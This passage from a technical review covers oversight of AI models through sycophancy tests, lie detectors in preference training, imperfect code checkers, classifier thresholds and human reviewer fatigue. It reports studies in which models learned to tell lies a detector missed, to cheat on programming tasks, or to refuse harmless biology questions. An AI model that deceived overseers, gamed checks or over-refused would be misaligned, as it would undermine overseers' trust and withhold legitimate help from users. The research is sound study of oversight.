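More capable models resist false claims better. In Çelebi and colleagues' test, GPT-4 chose the expert's wrong answer 80% of the time and its accuracy fell from 72% to 18%, while GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 16% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 no more than 11%. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the rate fell from 94% to 69% and then 36% as the models grew from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the test of reversed stances, general capability had a similar relationship with resistance among the 12 models with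 a capability measure. This fits the prediction that a model confident of the truth gives few answers that agree with a false claim, so training has few to amplify.

Part of the difference comes from how Çelebi and colleagues count, because a model that would have gotten a question wrong anyway will sometimes pick the expert's answer by coincidence. The smallest Qwen model was right 44% of the time without any claim, so if its mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would have matched the expert about 19% of the time by chance.

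The same progress is not visible in conversations and personal advice. Five of the eight models in *FIGS*, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, failed about half or more of the sycophancy conversations. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and it almost never gave in to a false expert, but Ye and colleagues note that it remained substantially sycophantic on the advice questions in *ELEPHANT*. Google's models again rank both best and worst. Gemini 3 Flash was the steadiest at holding a stance and Gemini 3.8 Flash was the worst in conversation, but these are different versions on different tests.

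Researchers have concentrated on the form of sycophancy in which models have improved most. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered models that openly give way on a checkable claim, and only one covered models that quietly lower their standards to suit the user's supposed ability. Developers can also train against the first kind more easily, because the reward model can score agreement against a known answer. For advice, they usually have only someone's approval to train on. In *FIGS*, instructing models to put accuracy first reduced the failures but made all eight models more likely to fail by being cold.

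## Thresholds for detectors used in training

If labellers sometimes reward lies, a developer can give them a lie detector, but must decide how strict to make it. Cundy and Gleave varied the detector's threshold and measured how often the trained models lied. Their results suggest that a threshold suited to a finished model can be far too lenient for one still being trained.

### A lie detector for labellers

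Their dataset, DolusChat, contains about 65,000 simulated conversations. Each includes background facts for an AI assistant, a user's question and two possible responses, one truthful and one that the facts contradict. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

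The procedure assumes two groups of labellers. Expensive labellers recognise lies and mark them down, while cheap labellers usually prefer a lie to the truth. The developer pays for expensive labels on 5% of the data and uses them to train the detector. The detector is a simple classifier that reads the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. It then checks the remaining responses. Those it flags go to the expensive labellers, and the rest go to the cheap ones.

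Cundy and Gleave simulated the human labellers by giving an undetected lie a reward of 2, the truth a reward of 1 and a detected lie a reward of −1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the simulated labellers choose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie over the truth 12% of the time. (The paper prints 5% for the second figure, but its rewards imply 12%.) Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on these choices, then trained Llama against the reward model. The detector wasn't used after the labelling, so it could affect the trained model only through the labels.

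A threshold that flagged 0.1% of truthful responses caught about 68% of lies, and one that flagged 1% caught about 91%. Both pairs of rates imply a d′ of about 3.6, so the two settings differ only in threshold, by about 0.8 standard deviations. Catching more than 99% of lies required flagging over 10% of truthful responses.

### Honest and deceptive models

In *on-policy* training, a model writes its own responses and learns from the rewards they receive. The share of deceptive responses rose above 85% when the detector's catch rate fell below roughly 70–75%. The original Llama model lied in about 22% of its responses. One training run with a detector that caught 95% of lies lowered this to 8%, and another with a detector that caught 57% raised it to 93%. The detector used in training missed nearly all of the deceptive models' lies.

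The change is larger than one would expect from the labels alone. At a catch rate of 68%, the simulated labellers prefer the lie in fewer than a third of all pairs, so a model that copied their average preference would lie less than a third of the time. On-policy training instead pushes the model towards whatever earns the most reward, which is an undetected lie.

In *off-policy* training, where the model learns from a fixed set of examples, deception stayed under 25% at realistic catch rates and rose gradually as the detector became more lenient. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration, since a model that learns from fixed pairs gets no scores for its own attempts. Off-policy training is therefore safer in this respect, but it usually produces somewhat weaker models.

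The 70–75% threshold varies with the reward model. In a separate comparison, the switch to honesty came at a catch rate of about 60% with the ordinary reward model and about 75% with one that had learned directly from the true rewards. The more accurate reward model needed a stricter detector, presumably because it had learned more precisely which lies the labellers would reward.

### Why catching a third of lies was not enough

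Cundy and Gleave give a formula for the average reward from lying. If the detector catches a share *c* of lies, the average is

$$2(1-c) - c = 2 - 3c$$

The paper does not give the break-even point, but setting the expected reward for lying equal to 1, the reward for the truth, yields it. If the model does not adapt its lies to the detector, honesty earns a higher expected reward once the detector catches more than one third of them. The observed switch came at about twice that rate.

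The likely reason is that researchers measure the catch rate on lies in the dataset, whereas a model in training can tell different ones. Lying earns more reward on average than honesty whenever the detector catches fewer than a third of the lies the model actually tells. At the lenient setting, the detector misses 32% of the dataset's lies, so its miss rate would only have to roughly double to reach that point. At the stricter setting it misses 9%, and the rate would have to rise more than sevenfold. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that a stricter threshold makes rewarded lies harder to find but does not remove the incentive to lie. At any catch rate below 100%, a lie that the detector misses still earns the most reward.

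A developer might use a detector instead of sending random responses to the expensive labellers, because random review would have to cover a third of all responses to reach the same break-even point. In one of the paper's examples, 10% of 120,000 responses are lies, and a cheap detector catches 80% of them while flagging 5% of truthful responses. This takes 18,000 expensive reviews, or 15% of the total, including the labels needed to train the detector. If the same number of responses were reviewed at random, the average reward for lying would be 1.55, which is higher than the reward for honesty. (The paper prints 1.475, but its formula gives 1.55.) With the detector, the average reward for lying is −0.4, provided that the model does not learn to avoid detection.

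### What the KL penalty contributes

The KL penalty favoured honesty in this experiment because the original model was mostly honest. At a catch rate of about 68%, deception fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave strengthened the penalty. When they set its coefficient below 0.05, half the default or less, about 90% of responses were undetected lies. The penalty mattered much less at a catch rate of about 91%, and it made no significant difference to off-policy training.

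The selection formula that describes how RLHF spreads agreement also applies here. The table assumes that a model starts by lying in 20% of its responses, that the detector catches those lies at the measured rates, and that the reward model reproduces the intended rewards exactly. It shows how many responses would be undetected lies after training at different strengths, where a weaker KL penalty means stronger training.

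| Strength of training | 68% catch rate | 91% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 14% |
| 4 | 81% | 55% |
| 6 | 97% | 90% |

With a perfect reward model, the stricter threshold would only postpone the problem. The experiment's default penalty corresponds to a nominal strength of 10, where the formula predicts almost nothing but lies in both columns. Yet the real models stayed mostly honest when the detector caught at least 90% of lies.

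Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model had too few examples of undetected lies to learn that they earned more reward than the truth. If so, these models were honest partly because the reward model was limited, and a developer with more data or a better reward model might need an even stricter detector. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. As the catch rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the more accurate reward model recognised rose from about 35% to 55%, while deception jumped from about 25% to 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the increase in recognised lies could account for the whole jump in deception.

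### A fixed model and a model in training

Whether the stricter setting is worth its extra rejection errors depends on whether the model can respond to it. Suppose an overseer uses the detector to check 10,000 outputs from a finished model, 100 of which are lies. This calculation applies the measured rates to a base rate that Cundy and Gleave did not test.

| | Truthful outputs flagged | Lies caught | Lies missed |
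|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient setting | 10 | 68 | 32 |
| Stricter setting | 99 | 91 | 9 |

The stricter setting adds about 89 rejection errors and catches 23 more lies, so the lenient setting is better whenever a missed lie is less than about 3.9 times as bad as a rejection error. This is the likelihood-ratio rule applied to a choice between two thresholds. The answer depends heavily on the base rate. If half the outputs were lies, as in DolusChat, the stricter setting would add only 45 rejection errors and catch 1,150 more lies, so it would be better even if a missed lie were only a twentieth as bad as a rejection error.

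Now suppose the developer also uses the same detector to label training data, and the finished model produces 10,000 outputs. If training at the lenient setting produces a model that lies 90% of the time, and training at the stricter setting produces one that lies 10% of the time, the stricter setting results in 8,000 fewer lies. These rates roughly match the contrast between the deceptive and honest on-policy models. If the detector misses nearly all of the lies in both cases, the stricter setting adds only about 89 rejection errors when the overseer checks the outputs. The lenient setting would be better only if a missed lie did less than about one ninetieth as much harm as a rejection error.

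The difference may not be the same size on real questions, because most of them, unlike DolusChat's, are not designed to tempt a model to lie. But the reason for the difference is general. With a finished model, the threshold determines which outputs the overseer accepts. In training, it also affects which outputs the model will produce later, so the harm from a lenient threshold includes the lies the model learns to tell. As in models of strategic classification, the developer has to choose the threshold that works best after the model has adapted to it.

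Small mistakes in setting the threshold can also matter more in training. For a fixed model, moving the threshold slightly changes both error rates slightly. But near the switch in Cundy and Gleave's on-policy results, a few percentage points in the catch rate could separate a mostly honest model from a mostly deceptive one. The switch also moved with the reward model and the KL penalty, so a developer who doesn't know exactly where it is has good reason to leave a wide margin.

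A developer could use a strict threshold for labelling and a more lenient one for monitoring the finished model, but would first have to measure the detector's catch rate again on that model's outputs. In the 2025 experiment, many of the lies from the model trained at a 57% catch rate still scored higher than truthful responses. A stricter threshold could have caught some of them, but it would also have caused more rejection errors.

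### Random errors and errors a model can learn to cause

Research on automatic checkers, which test a model's mathematical answers or programs during training, helps explain why some inaccurate judges do little harm. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses the checker's verdict as the reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses checkers whose errors do not depend on the model's behaviour. Let *J* be the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Training improves the model if *J* is positive and makes it worse if *J* is negative. A checker that accepted 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones would therefore still improve the model, though slowly.

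Experiments with artificial errors gave broadly similar results. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model's best average score on unit tests was 0.892 when the checker made each kind of error 5% of the time, and 0.851 when it made each kind 40% of the time. Nearly all the results come from single runs, so small differences mean little. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied real errors, in tests that let some wrong programs pass, and found that training did not make such programs more common in any of three model families.

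In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas acceptance errors that the model can learn to trigger can stop the model from improving or make it collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first. In one controlled experiment they describe, an error of this kind reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Another that benefited the model only half the time did no such harm, because the model gained too little from it.

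A lie detector's mistakes are probably learnable rather than random, because a detector that misses one lie will probably miss similar ones. That would explain why the one-third rule failed even though it correctly describes the average reward from the lies in the dataset. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates for checkers come from fixed sets of outputs, so, like results from similar tests of reward models, they may not hold once training changes the outputs.

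### Larger models

Later work has produced mostly honest models with the same method at much larger scales. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), including Cundy and Gleave, trained Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion. They adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model moved about equally far from its starting point. When the detector caught 99% of lies in the labelled data, undetected lies made up 34% of the smallest Llama model's responses and 14% of the largest one's.

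This result wasn't guaranteed, because larger reward models might have learned the cheap labellers' preference for undetected lies more accurately, as they did at catch rates of 80% or less. But larger models also lied less before any of this training. The smallest lied in about 80% of their responses and the largest in fewer than 20%. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that a model's honesty before reinforcement learning affected the final result about as much as the reward model's preferences did. The fall from 34% to 14% is therefore good evidence that the method can work on large models, but it doesn't show that detectors become more effective at making models honest as models grow. The result for the largest model also comes from a single run.

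In the later experiments, deception rose more gradually as the catch rate fell, without the sharp switch seen in 2025. This was probably because the researchers controlled the KL divergence differently and trained the reward model for half as long. A developer therefore can't rely on a particular catch rate to separate safe training from unsafe training.

The measured rates also depend on how strict the judge is. Both studies used GPT-4o to decide which responses were deceptive, but Hollinsworth and colleagues gave it a broader definition of deception. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained at a catch rate of 70%, GPT-4o classed 57.5% of responses as deceptive under the earlier instructions and 74% under the new ones. A human reviewer agreed with the stricter judge on 28 of the 33 responses where the two disagreed. The original study may therefore have underestimated how often some of its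 models lied.

The researchers also tested a version that penalises every flagged response without sending it to an expensive labeller. Rejection errors are more worrying here because they teach the model that some truthful responses are bad. In preliminary tests of this version, Cundy and Gleave had seen deception rise again at catch rates above 90%. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no such increase, even when the detector flagged about half of all truthful responses.

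The average rewards may explain this. If the detector flags a share *r* of truthful responses, a truthful response gets an average reward of 1 − 2*r*. When *r* is 50%, that average is 0, while a lie averages −0.97 if the detector catches 99% of lies. Honesty is still rewarded more than lying, but the gap is only about half what it would be if the detector never flagged truthful responses.

### Detectors that supply the reward directly

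Some developers skip the labellers and use a detector's score as part of the reward. This puts more pressure on the detector, because the model receives feedback from it on every attempt. This approach has still worked in some experiments.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained a detector of cheating on programming tasks and used its score to penalise an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a strong penalty, the share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. The model continued writing honest, correct solutions, and the detector remained accurate as the model changed. The starting rates were high because the instructions encouraged cheating. Under one set of neutral instructions, the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of attempts. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can suppress common cheating, but it is weaker evidence about rare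 cheating.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used detectors to reward a 12-billion-parameter Google model for retracting or correcting its false claims. Their complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer of them on its own. The rest came from a monitor that found doubtful claims and prompted the model to fix them as it wrote. The 58% reduction is therefore better evidence about detectors that stay in use after training than about what the model learned from them.

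### Lies unlike the detector's examples

The studies by Cundy and Gleave and by Hollinsworth and colleagues share several limits. Both used DolusChat to train the models and fixed rules to simulate the labellers, and every comparison paired a truthful response with a lie. Real labellers also compare two honest answers of different quality, and their ability to spot lies varies. The tests on larger models had the same limits.

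The detectors may also be much weaker against lies that models tell without being instructed to. Hollinsworth and colleagues had Llama models write truthful and deceptive responses. Most of the lies followed instructions to deceive, but 271 of the 8-billion-parameter model's 2,979 lies and 122 of the 70-billion-parameter model's 2,928 were spontaneous. The detector recognised instructed lies almost perfectly but flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

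Many of the spontaneous lies were subtle, and some revealed nearly as much as the truthful response, so the figures may exaggerate how weak detection is. But if a developer's labelled data consisted of such lies and the rewards were the same, a 9% catch rate would give lying an average reward of 1.73, far above the reward for honesty. Catching 99% of instructed lies does not show that a detector will catch spontaneous ones.

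Detectors also become less accurate when the data differ from their training data. The next table shows results from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who trained detectors on DolusChat or on one of two other datasets, tested them all on DolusChat and set each to catch 90% of lies. MASK contains conversations that put a model under pressure to lie, and TrueFalseFacts contains simple true and false statements. The d′ values are calculated from the two rates, assuming the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

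| Detector's training data | Model | Truthful responses flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | Llama | 0.3% | 4.0 |
| MASK | Llama | 3.7% | 3.1 |
| TrueFalseFacts | Llama | 14% | 2.4 |
| DolusChat | Qwen | 1.9% | 3.4 |
| MASK | Qwen | 43–67% | 0.8–1.5 |

The transferred detectors still produced models about as honest as those trained with the original detector, because the researchers kept the catch rate high and accepted the extra rejection errors. This policy could be impractical where lies are rare. If 100 of 10,000 outputs were lies, even the better transferred Qwen detector would flag more than 4,200 truthful outputs to catch 90 lies.

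## The cost of rejecting good outputs

The harm from thousands of false alarms depends on what happens to the flagged outputs next. If a second reviewer can clear each one in a few seconds, the harm is small. It is larger if a user never gets the answer, or if training penalises the outputs and the model learns to avoid whatever set off the detector.

### Refused answers, returned work and wasted reviews

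*RefusalBench* (2026), which tests how language models respond to prompts about biological research, includes 12 harmless prompts, each tried five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of these attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Their overall refusal rates imply that both models refused all 120 attempts on the other prompts. Opus 4.7 therefore refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Sonnet 4.6 without refusing any more of the others. Twelve prompts are too few to give precise rates, and the results also depend on framing. Sonnet 4.6 refused 61.7% of the harmless attempts under one alternative framing.

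Anthropic later accepted this kind of loss on purpose when it launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this happen on about 8% of its tasks, most of them science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced a revised classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, so by the company's own standard most of the earlier fallbacks had been unnecessary. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no catch rates, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from better separating harmful requests from harmless ones and how much from a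 more lenient threshold.

Rejecting correct work can do fairly little harm if someone else can redo it. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 500 school mathematics problems, each once with a valid hint and once with a misleading one. A method that supervised the model's reasoning stopped it from following any misleading hints, but the model also rejected 12% of the valid ones. With the alternative methods, it accepted every valid hint but followed 8–11% of the misleading ones. After rejecting a hint, the model worked out the answer itself, which mostly just took extra computation and did not make it less accurate.

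If misleading and valid hints were equally common, the new method would be better than the best alternative whenever following a misleading hint was at least 1.5 times as harmful as rejecting a valid one. If 90% of hints were valid, following a misleading hint would have to be about 14 times as harmful.

Reviewers' time is harder to replace than computation. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the widely used data-transfer program curl, wrote that only about 5% of the security reports curl had received that year identified a real vulnerability. He judged about a fifth of all reports to be worthless AI-generated text. Three or four people usually read each report, each spending half an hour or more. At those rates, the team spent at least 28 person-hours on false alarms for every real vulnerability.

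### Models that learn to disagree

A model that responds to a user's correction is also judging whether the correction is right. It makes an acceptance error if it adopts a wrong correction and a rejection error if it dismisses a right one. Training against sycophancy can reduce acceptance errors by teaching the model to sound less agreeable, without making it better at recognising when the user is wrong.

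*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared several remedies for sycophancy on three models with about 7 billion parameters. One was training them on synthetic examples of disagreement with incorrect prompts. To test for overcorrection, the researchers took 1,000 questions that the models had answered incorrectly and added a tentative suggestion of the right answer. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5, which answered 56.7% of questions truthfully when no user misled it.

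| Remedy | Truthful answers when the user was wrong | Correct suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | not reported |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Training on examples of disagreement | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| Reinforcement learning that also rewards useful reasoning steps | 50.3% | 79.6% |

The other two models accepted even fewer correct suggestions after training on disagreement, 35.2% and 27.4%. Beigi and colleagues do not report how many the untreated models accepted, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The training also didn't help when users challenged an answer the model had already given. Llama 2 had learned to disagree with errors in the user's question, but under this kind of pressure it stayed truthful only 8.2% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the untreated model. Its disagreement seems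 to have depended on the form of the prompt. The last row shows that a model can reduce one error without increasing the other.

If the user in a test is always wrong, a model that ignores every user gets a perfect score. Çelebi and colleagues' test of false claims by supposed experts has this weakness. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, avoided it by having users take each side of 25 topics in turn. He then altered the internal activity of a small Llama model to make it agree less. Agreement on matters of taste, such as whether cats or dogs are better, fell by more than three quarters. Agreement with plainly false statements, such as that the Earth is flat, was already below 6%, so it could hardly fall. But agreement with the corresponding true statements, such as that the Earth is round or that vaccines do not cause autism, fell by a fifth. If Buchan had tested only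 the false statements, he would have missed this damage.

### Changing to a right answer or a wrong one

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. They counted changes from wrong to right as "progressive" sycophancy and changes from right to wrong as "regressive". Progressive changes made up 43.5% of the 15,345 responses and regressive ones 14.7%, so three quarters of the changes counted in the study's 58% sycophancy rate were corrections.

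Both figures are shares of all responses, so they don't show how often a model kept a wrong answer after a challenge. If half of the original answers were wrong, the models corrected 87% of them. If 60% were wrong, they corrected 73%. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which uses the same test to study how sycophancy emerges in training, focuses on regressive changes because a change to the right answer is not clearly an error. That is a sensible way to measure sycophancy, but it leaves out the opposite failure, defending a wrong answer against a user who is right.

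Some current models that rarely give in to users also rarely accept better evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models suggestions that contradicted their answers and attributed each one either to the user or to a trustworthy source, such as a textbook or an expert. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of the trustworthy source's, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would look far better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it rejected nearly three quarters of the suggestions from sources that the prompt described as reliable.

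Opus 5 may have been surer of its answers. But when the researchers told models not to defer to users, the same model also became less willing to follow reliable sources, and the declines in deference to users and to reliable sources were closely correlated (0.87 for the four frontier models). When the researchers removed a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, those models also responded less to reliable corrections. They argue that an update should count as warranted if the evidence for it was good, even when the answer turns out to be wrong. By that standard, *SycEval* gives models too much credit when they yield to a weak argument that happens to be right.

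Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that part of this trade-off comes from not letting models finish their reasoning. He asked four small open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and ARC, a set of school science questions. He then told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and limited the length of their replies before reading their final answers.

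| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

With longer replies, the Qwen models corrected many more of their mistakes, while the share of right answers they abandoned changed much less. If a model abandons a share *k* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, being challenged raises its accuracy whenever its original accuracy is below

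$$\frac{c}{c+k}$$

For OLMo on the science questions, this break-even point is 74.2%. The model was already right 76.6% of the time, which is above that point, so the potential losses were larger than the potential gains.

The rule gives equal weight to losing a right answer and gaining one. In the second row of the table, challenges gained about 14.7 right answers per 100 questions and lost 9.0, so they would do more harm than good if losing a right answer mattered more than about 1.6 times as much as gaining one.

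Lee also tried to suppress caving by altering Qwen3-4B's internal activity. When the model had to answer without reasoning first, the intervention reduced the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero and the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy did not change. Lee did not repeat the test with Qwen giving full replies, and his models had at most 8 billion parameters, so his results don't rule out a real trade-off in frontier models.

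*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tested seven assistants on both correct and incorrect suggestions and found that willingness to update did not by itself imply selectivity, the ability to choose when to update. In signal detection theory, willingness reflects the threshold and selectivity reflects d′.

Overcorrection can also affect tone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which discourage, dismiss or lecture the user too much. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones, as expected from a stricter threshold.

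### How rare faults and false alarms change reviewers

People who search for something rare often miss it when it appears. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. In later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, false alarms fell as misses rose, so the searchers had mainly raised their thresholds for reporting a target.

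Under the likelihood-ratio rule, the threshold should be more lenient when faults are rare, provided that missing a fault and rejecting a good output are about equally harmful. Leniency is a mistake if a missed fault does enough harm to justify a strict threshold even when faults are rare.

The effect also occurs among experts. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases by themselves, so that half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

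This could weaken oversight that combines an automated filter with a human reviewer. Suppose 10% of outputs are bad and the filter removes nine tenths of the bad ones, so that about 1% of the outputs the reviewer sees are bad. If the reviewer's miss rate rises from 16% to 30%, as in the luggage task, 3% of the original bad outputs get past both. That is much better than the 16% the reviewer alone would miss, but nearly twice the 1.6% an organisation would expect if it assumed the miss rate would stay at 16%.

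*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to ignore warnings after receiving too many. In a 2017 study, Ancker and colleagues examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians whose software reminded them of recommended care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and acceptance also fell as more of the reminders repeated earlier ones. The study was observational, and some reminders probably deserved to be ignored. Still, it suggests that a stricter detector, by issuing more warnings, can make the person who receives them more lenient.

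No experiment appears to have established either effect for people who review text or code from language models. Gaube and colleagues write more generally that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective human oversight. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a program may behave differently from someone who looks at an image for a few seconds. The rarity of bad outputs matters more for an agent such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated in fewer than one in a hundred runs in Gray Swan's tests, than in Wen and colleagues' reading task, where many outputs were bad.

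### Severe harms and bypassed checks

Anthropic defends its broad biology classifier by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic, whereas legitimate users would only be frustrated. It adds that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months, so blocking biology questions let the model answer everyone else's questions sooner. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater cybersecurity capabilities, knowing that its classifiers would block some benign uses.

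This argument needs a limit, because a large enough harm would justify rejecting everything. *C*, the loss from accepting one bad output, is the harm of the whole catastrophe multiplied by the chance that this output leads to it. If a catastrophe would be a billion times as bad as one refused answer, but only one in a million harmful answers would lead to it, *C* is 1,000 times *B*. The chance is smaller if the user could have found the same help elsewhere, which is why Anthropic stresses that Fable 5 could give malicious users capabilities they could not get from other sources.

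The opposing argument is that people avoid a check that rejects too much. Anthropic's engineers made a version of it in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), where they wrote that constant approval requests in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, can lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. They responded by letting the agent act without asking inside a restricted environment, which cut requests by 84% in the company's own use. That figure doesn't measure how often tired users had approved something harmful.

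Even if everyone agrees about *C*, people can cancel the benefit of a stricter check by bypassing it. With a d′ of 2, a check with a threshold of 1 accepts 16% of bad outputs and rejects 16% of good ones. Raising the threshold to 2 means that the check accepts only 2.3% of bad outputs but rejects half of good ones. If people then send 14% of all work around the check, and that work is as likely to be bad as the rest, just as many bad outputs get through as before. The organisation still rejects half of the good work that people submit to the check.

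The case for strictness is therefore strongest where users cannot bypass the check or find a substitute. A chatbot user cannot switch off the provider's classifier but may be able to switch to another company's model. A programmer who can turn off approval requests can avoid the check even more easily. But safety does not necessarily require more refusals. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests while having one of the lowest rates of unnecessary refusal among recent models.

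Definitions of good oversight can also favour rejecting outputs. Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harms from an AI system. An overseer who blocked everything could do well by that definition. But the most demanding form of oversight they describe requires people to trust a system that is working well and to limit the risks that their own interventions create.

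### Setting the cost ratio from a tolerance for false alarms

Few people can say how many times worse one error is than the other, but they may be able to say how many false alarms they would accept. One question to ask them is how many good outputs they would reject to stop *one more* bad one. At the best threshold, the answer is the cost ratio, because the borderline outputs contain *C*/*B* good ones for every bad one. Another is how many false alarms they would accept *on average* for each bad output caught. This is easier to answer from experience, but it gives a smaller number, because most of the bad outputs a check catches are easier to recognise than the borderline ones.

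Suppose a manager would accept an average of three false alarms for each faulty program that reviewers catch. One program in ten is faulty and the reviewers have a d′ of 2. The threshold that produces this average is about 1.51. In every 1,000 programs, the reviewers then catch 93 of the 100 faulty ones and reject 280 of the 900 good ones. The cost ratio that would make this threshold the best one is the likelihood ratio at the threshold multiplied by the number of good programs for each faulty one:

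$$\frac{C}{B} = e^{d'(t - d'/2)} \times \frac{p}{1-p} = 2.8 \times 9 \approx 25$$

A tolerance of three false alarms per catch therefore implies that accepting a faulty program is about 25 times as bad as rejecting a good one. The manager should also say how many good programs they would reject to stop one more faulty one. If they say only five, their two answers conflict. A ratio of 5 implies a threshold of about 0.71, at which reviewers catch 76% of faulty programs and reject only about 10% of good ones. The manager may change either answer after seeing these figures.

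A manager should not reuse a tolerance for false alarms when the base rate of faults changes. If only 1% of programs were faulty, tolerating an average of three false alarms per catch would imply a cost ratio of about 8, and reviewers would catch only 40% of the faulty programs. To keep the ratio at 25, the manager would have to accept about seven false alarms per catch. As an AI model improves and its faults become rarer, overseers should therefore expect a larger share of alarms to be false.

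## Improving the evidence instead of moving the threshold

When accepting a bad output does a lot of harm and the cue is weak, no threshold works well. The overseer then needs evidence that separates good outputs from bad ones more clearly. Birds can get it by laying more distinctive eggs, labellers by using a lie detector, and developers by letting a reward model see the text that an answer is about. Better evidence has its own drawbacks, though, and training can make most kinds of it less reliable.

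### Adding a second cue

Suppose an overseer has two cues that make independent errors. Among outputs of the same quality, a misleadingly high value on one cue then doesn't make a high value on the other any more likely. If the overseer weights the cues correctly, their combined discriminability is

$$d'_{\text{both}} = \sqrt{d_1'^2 + d_2'^2}$$

so two cues with a d′ of 1 give 1.41 together. Averaging them keeps good and bad outputs equally far apart while some of the random errors cancel out. Errors that the cues share don't cancel. If two equally good cues have errors with a correlation of *r*, the formula becomes

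$$d'_{\text{both}} = d'\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+r}}$$

The table shows how much a second cue adds when each cue has a d′ of 1. The last two columns give the overseer's gain as a share of a perfect judge's gain.

| Evidence | d′ | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cue | 1.00 | 38% | 1% |
| Two cues, independent errors | 1.41 | 52% | 8% |
| Two cues, correlation 0.5 | 1.15 | 44% | 3% |
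| Two cues, correlation 0.9 | 1.03 | 39% | 1% |

A weaker cue has to be more independent of the existing cue to be useful. Adding a cue with a d′ of 0.5 to one with a d′ of 1 gives a combined d′ of 1.12 if their errors are independent, but adds nothing if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

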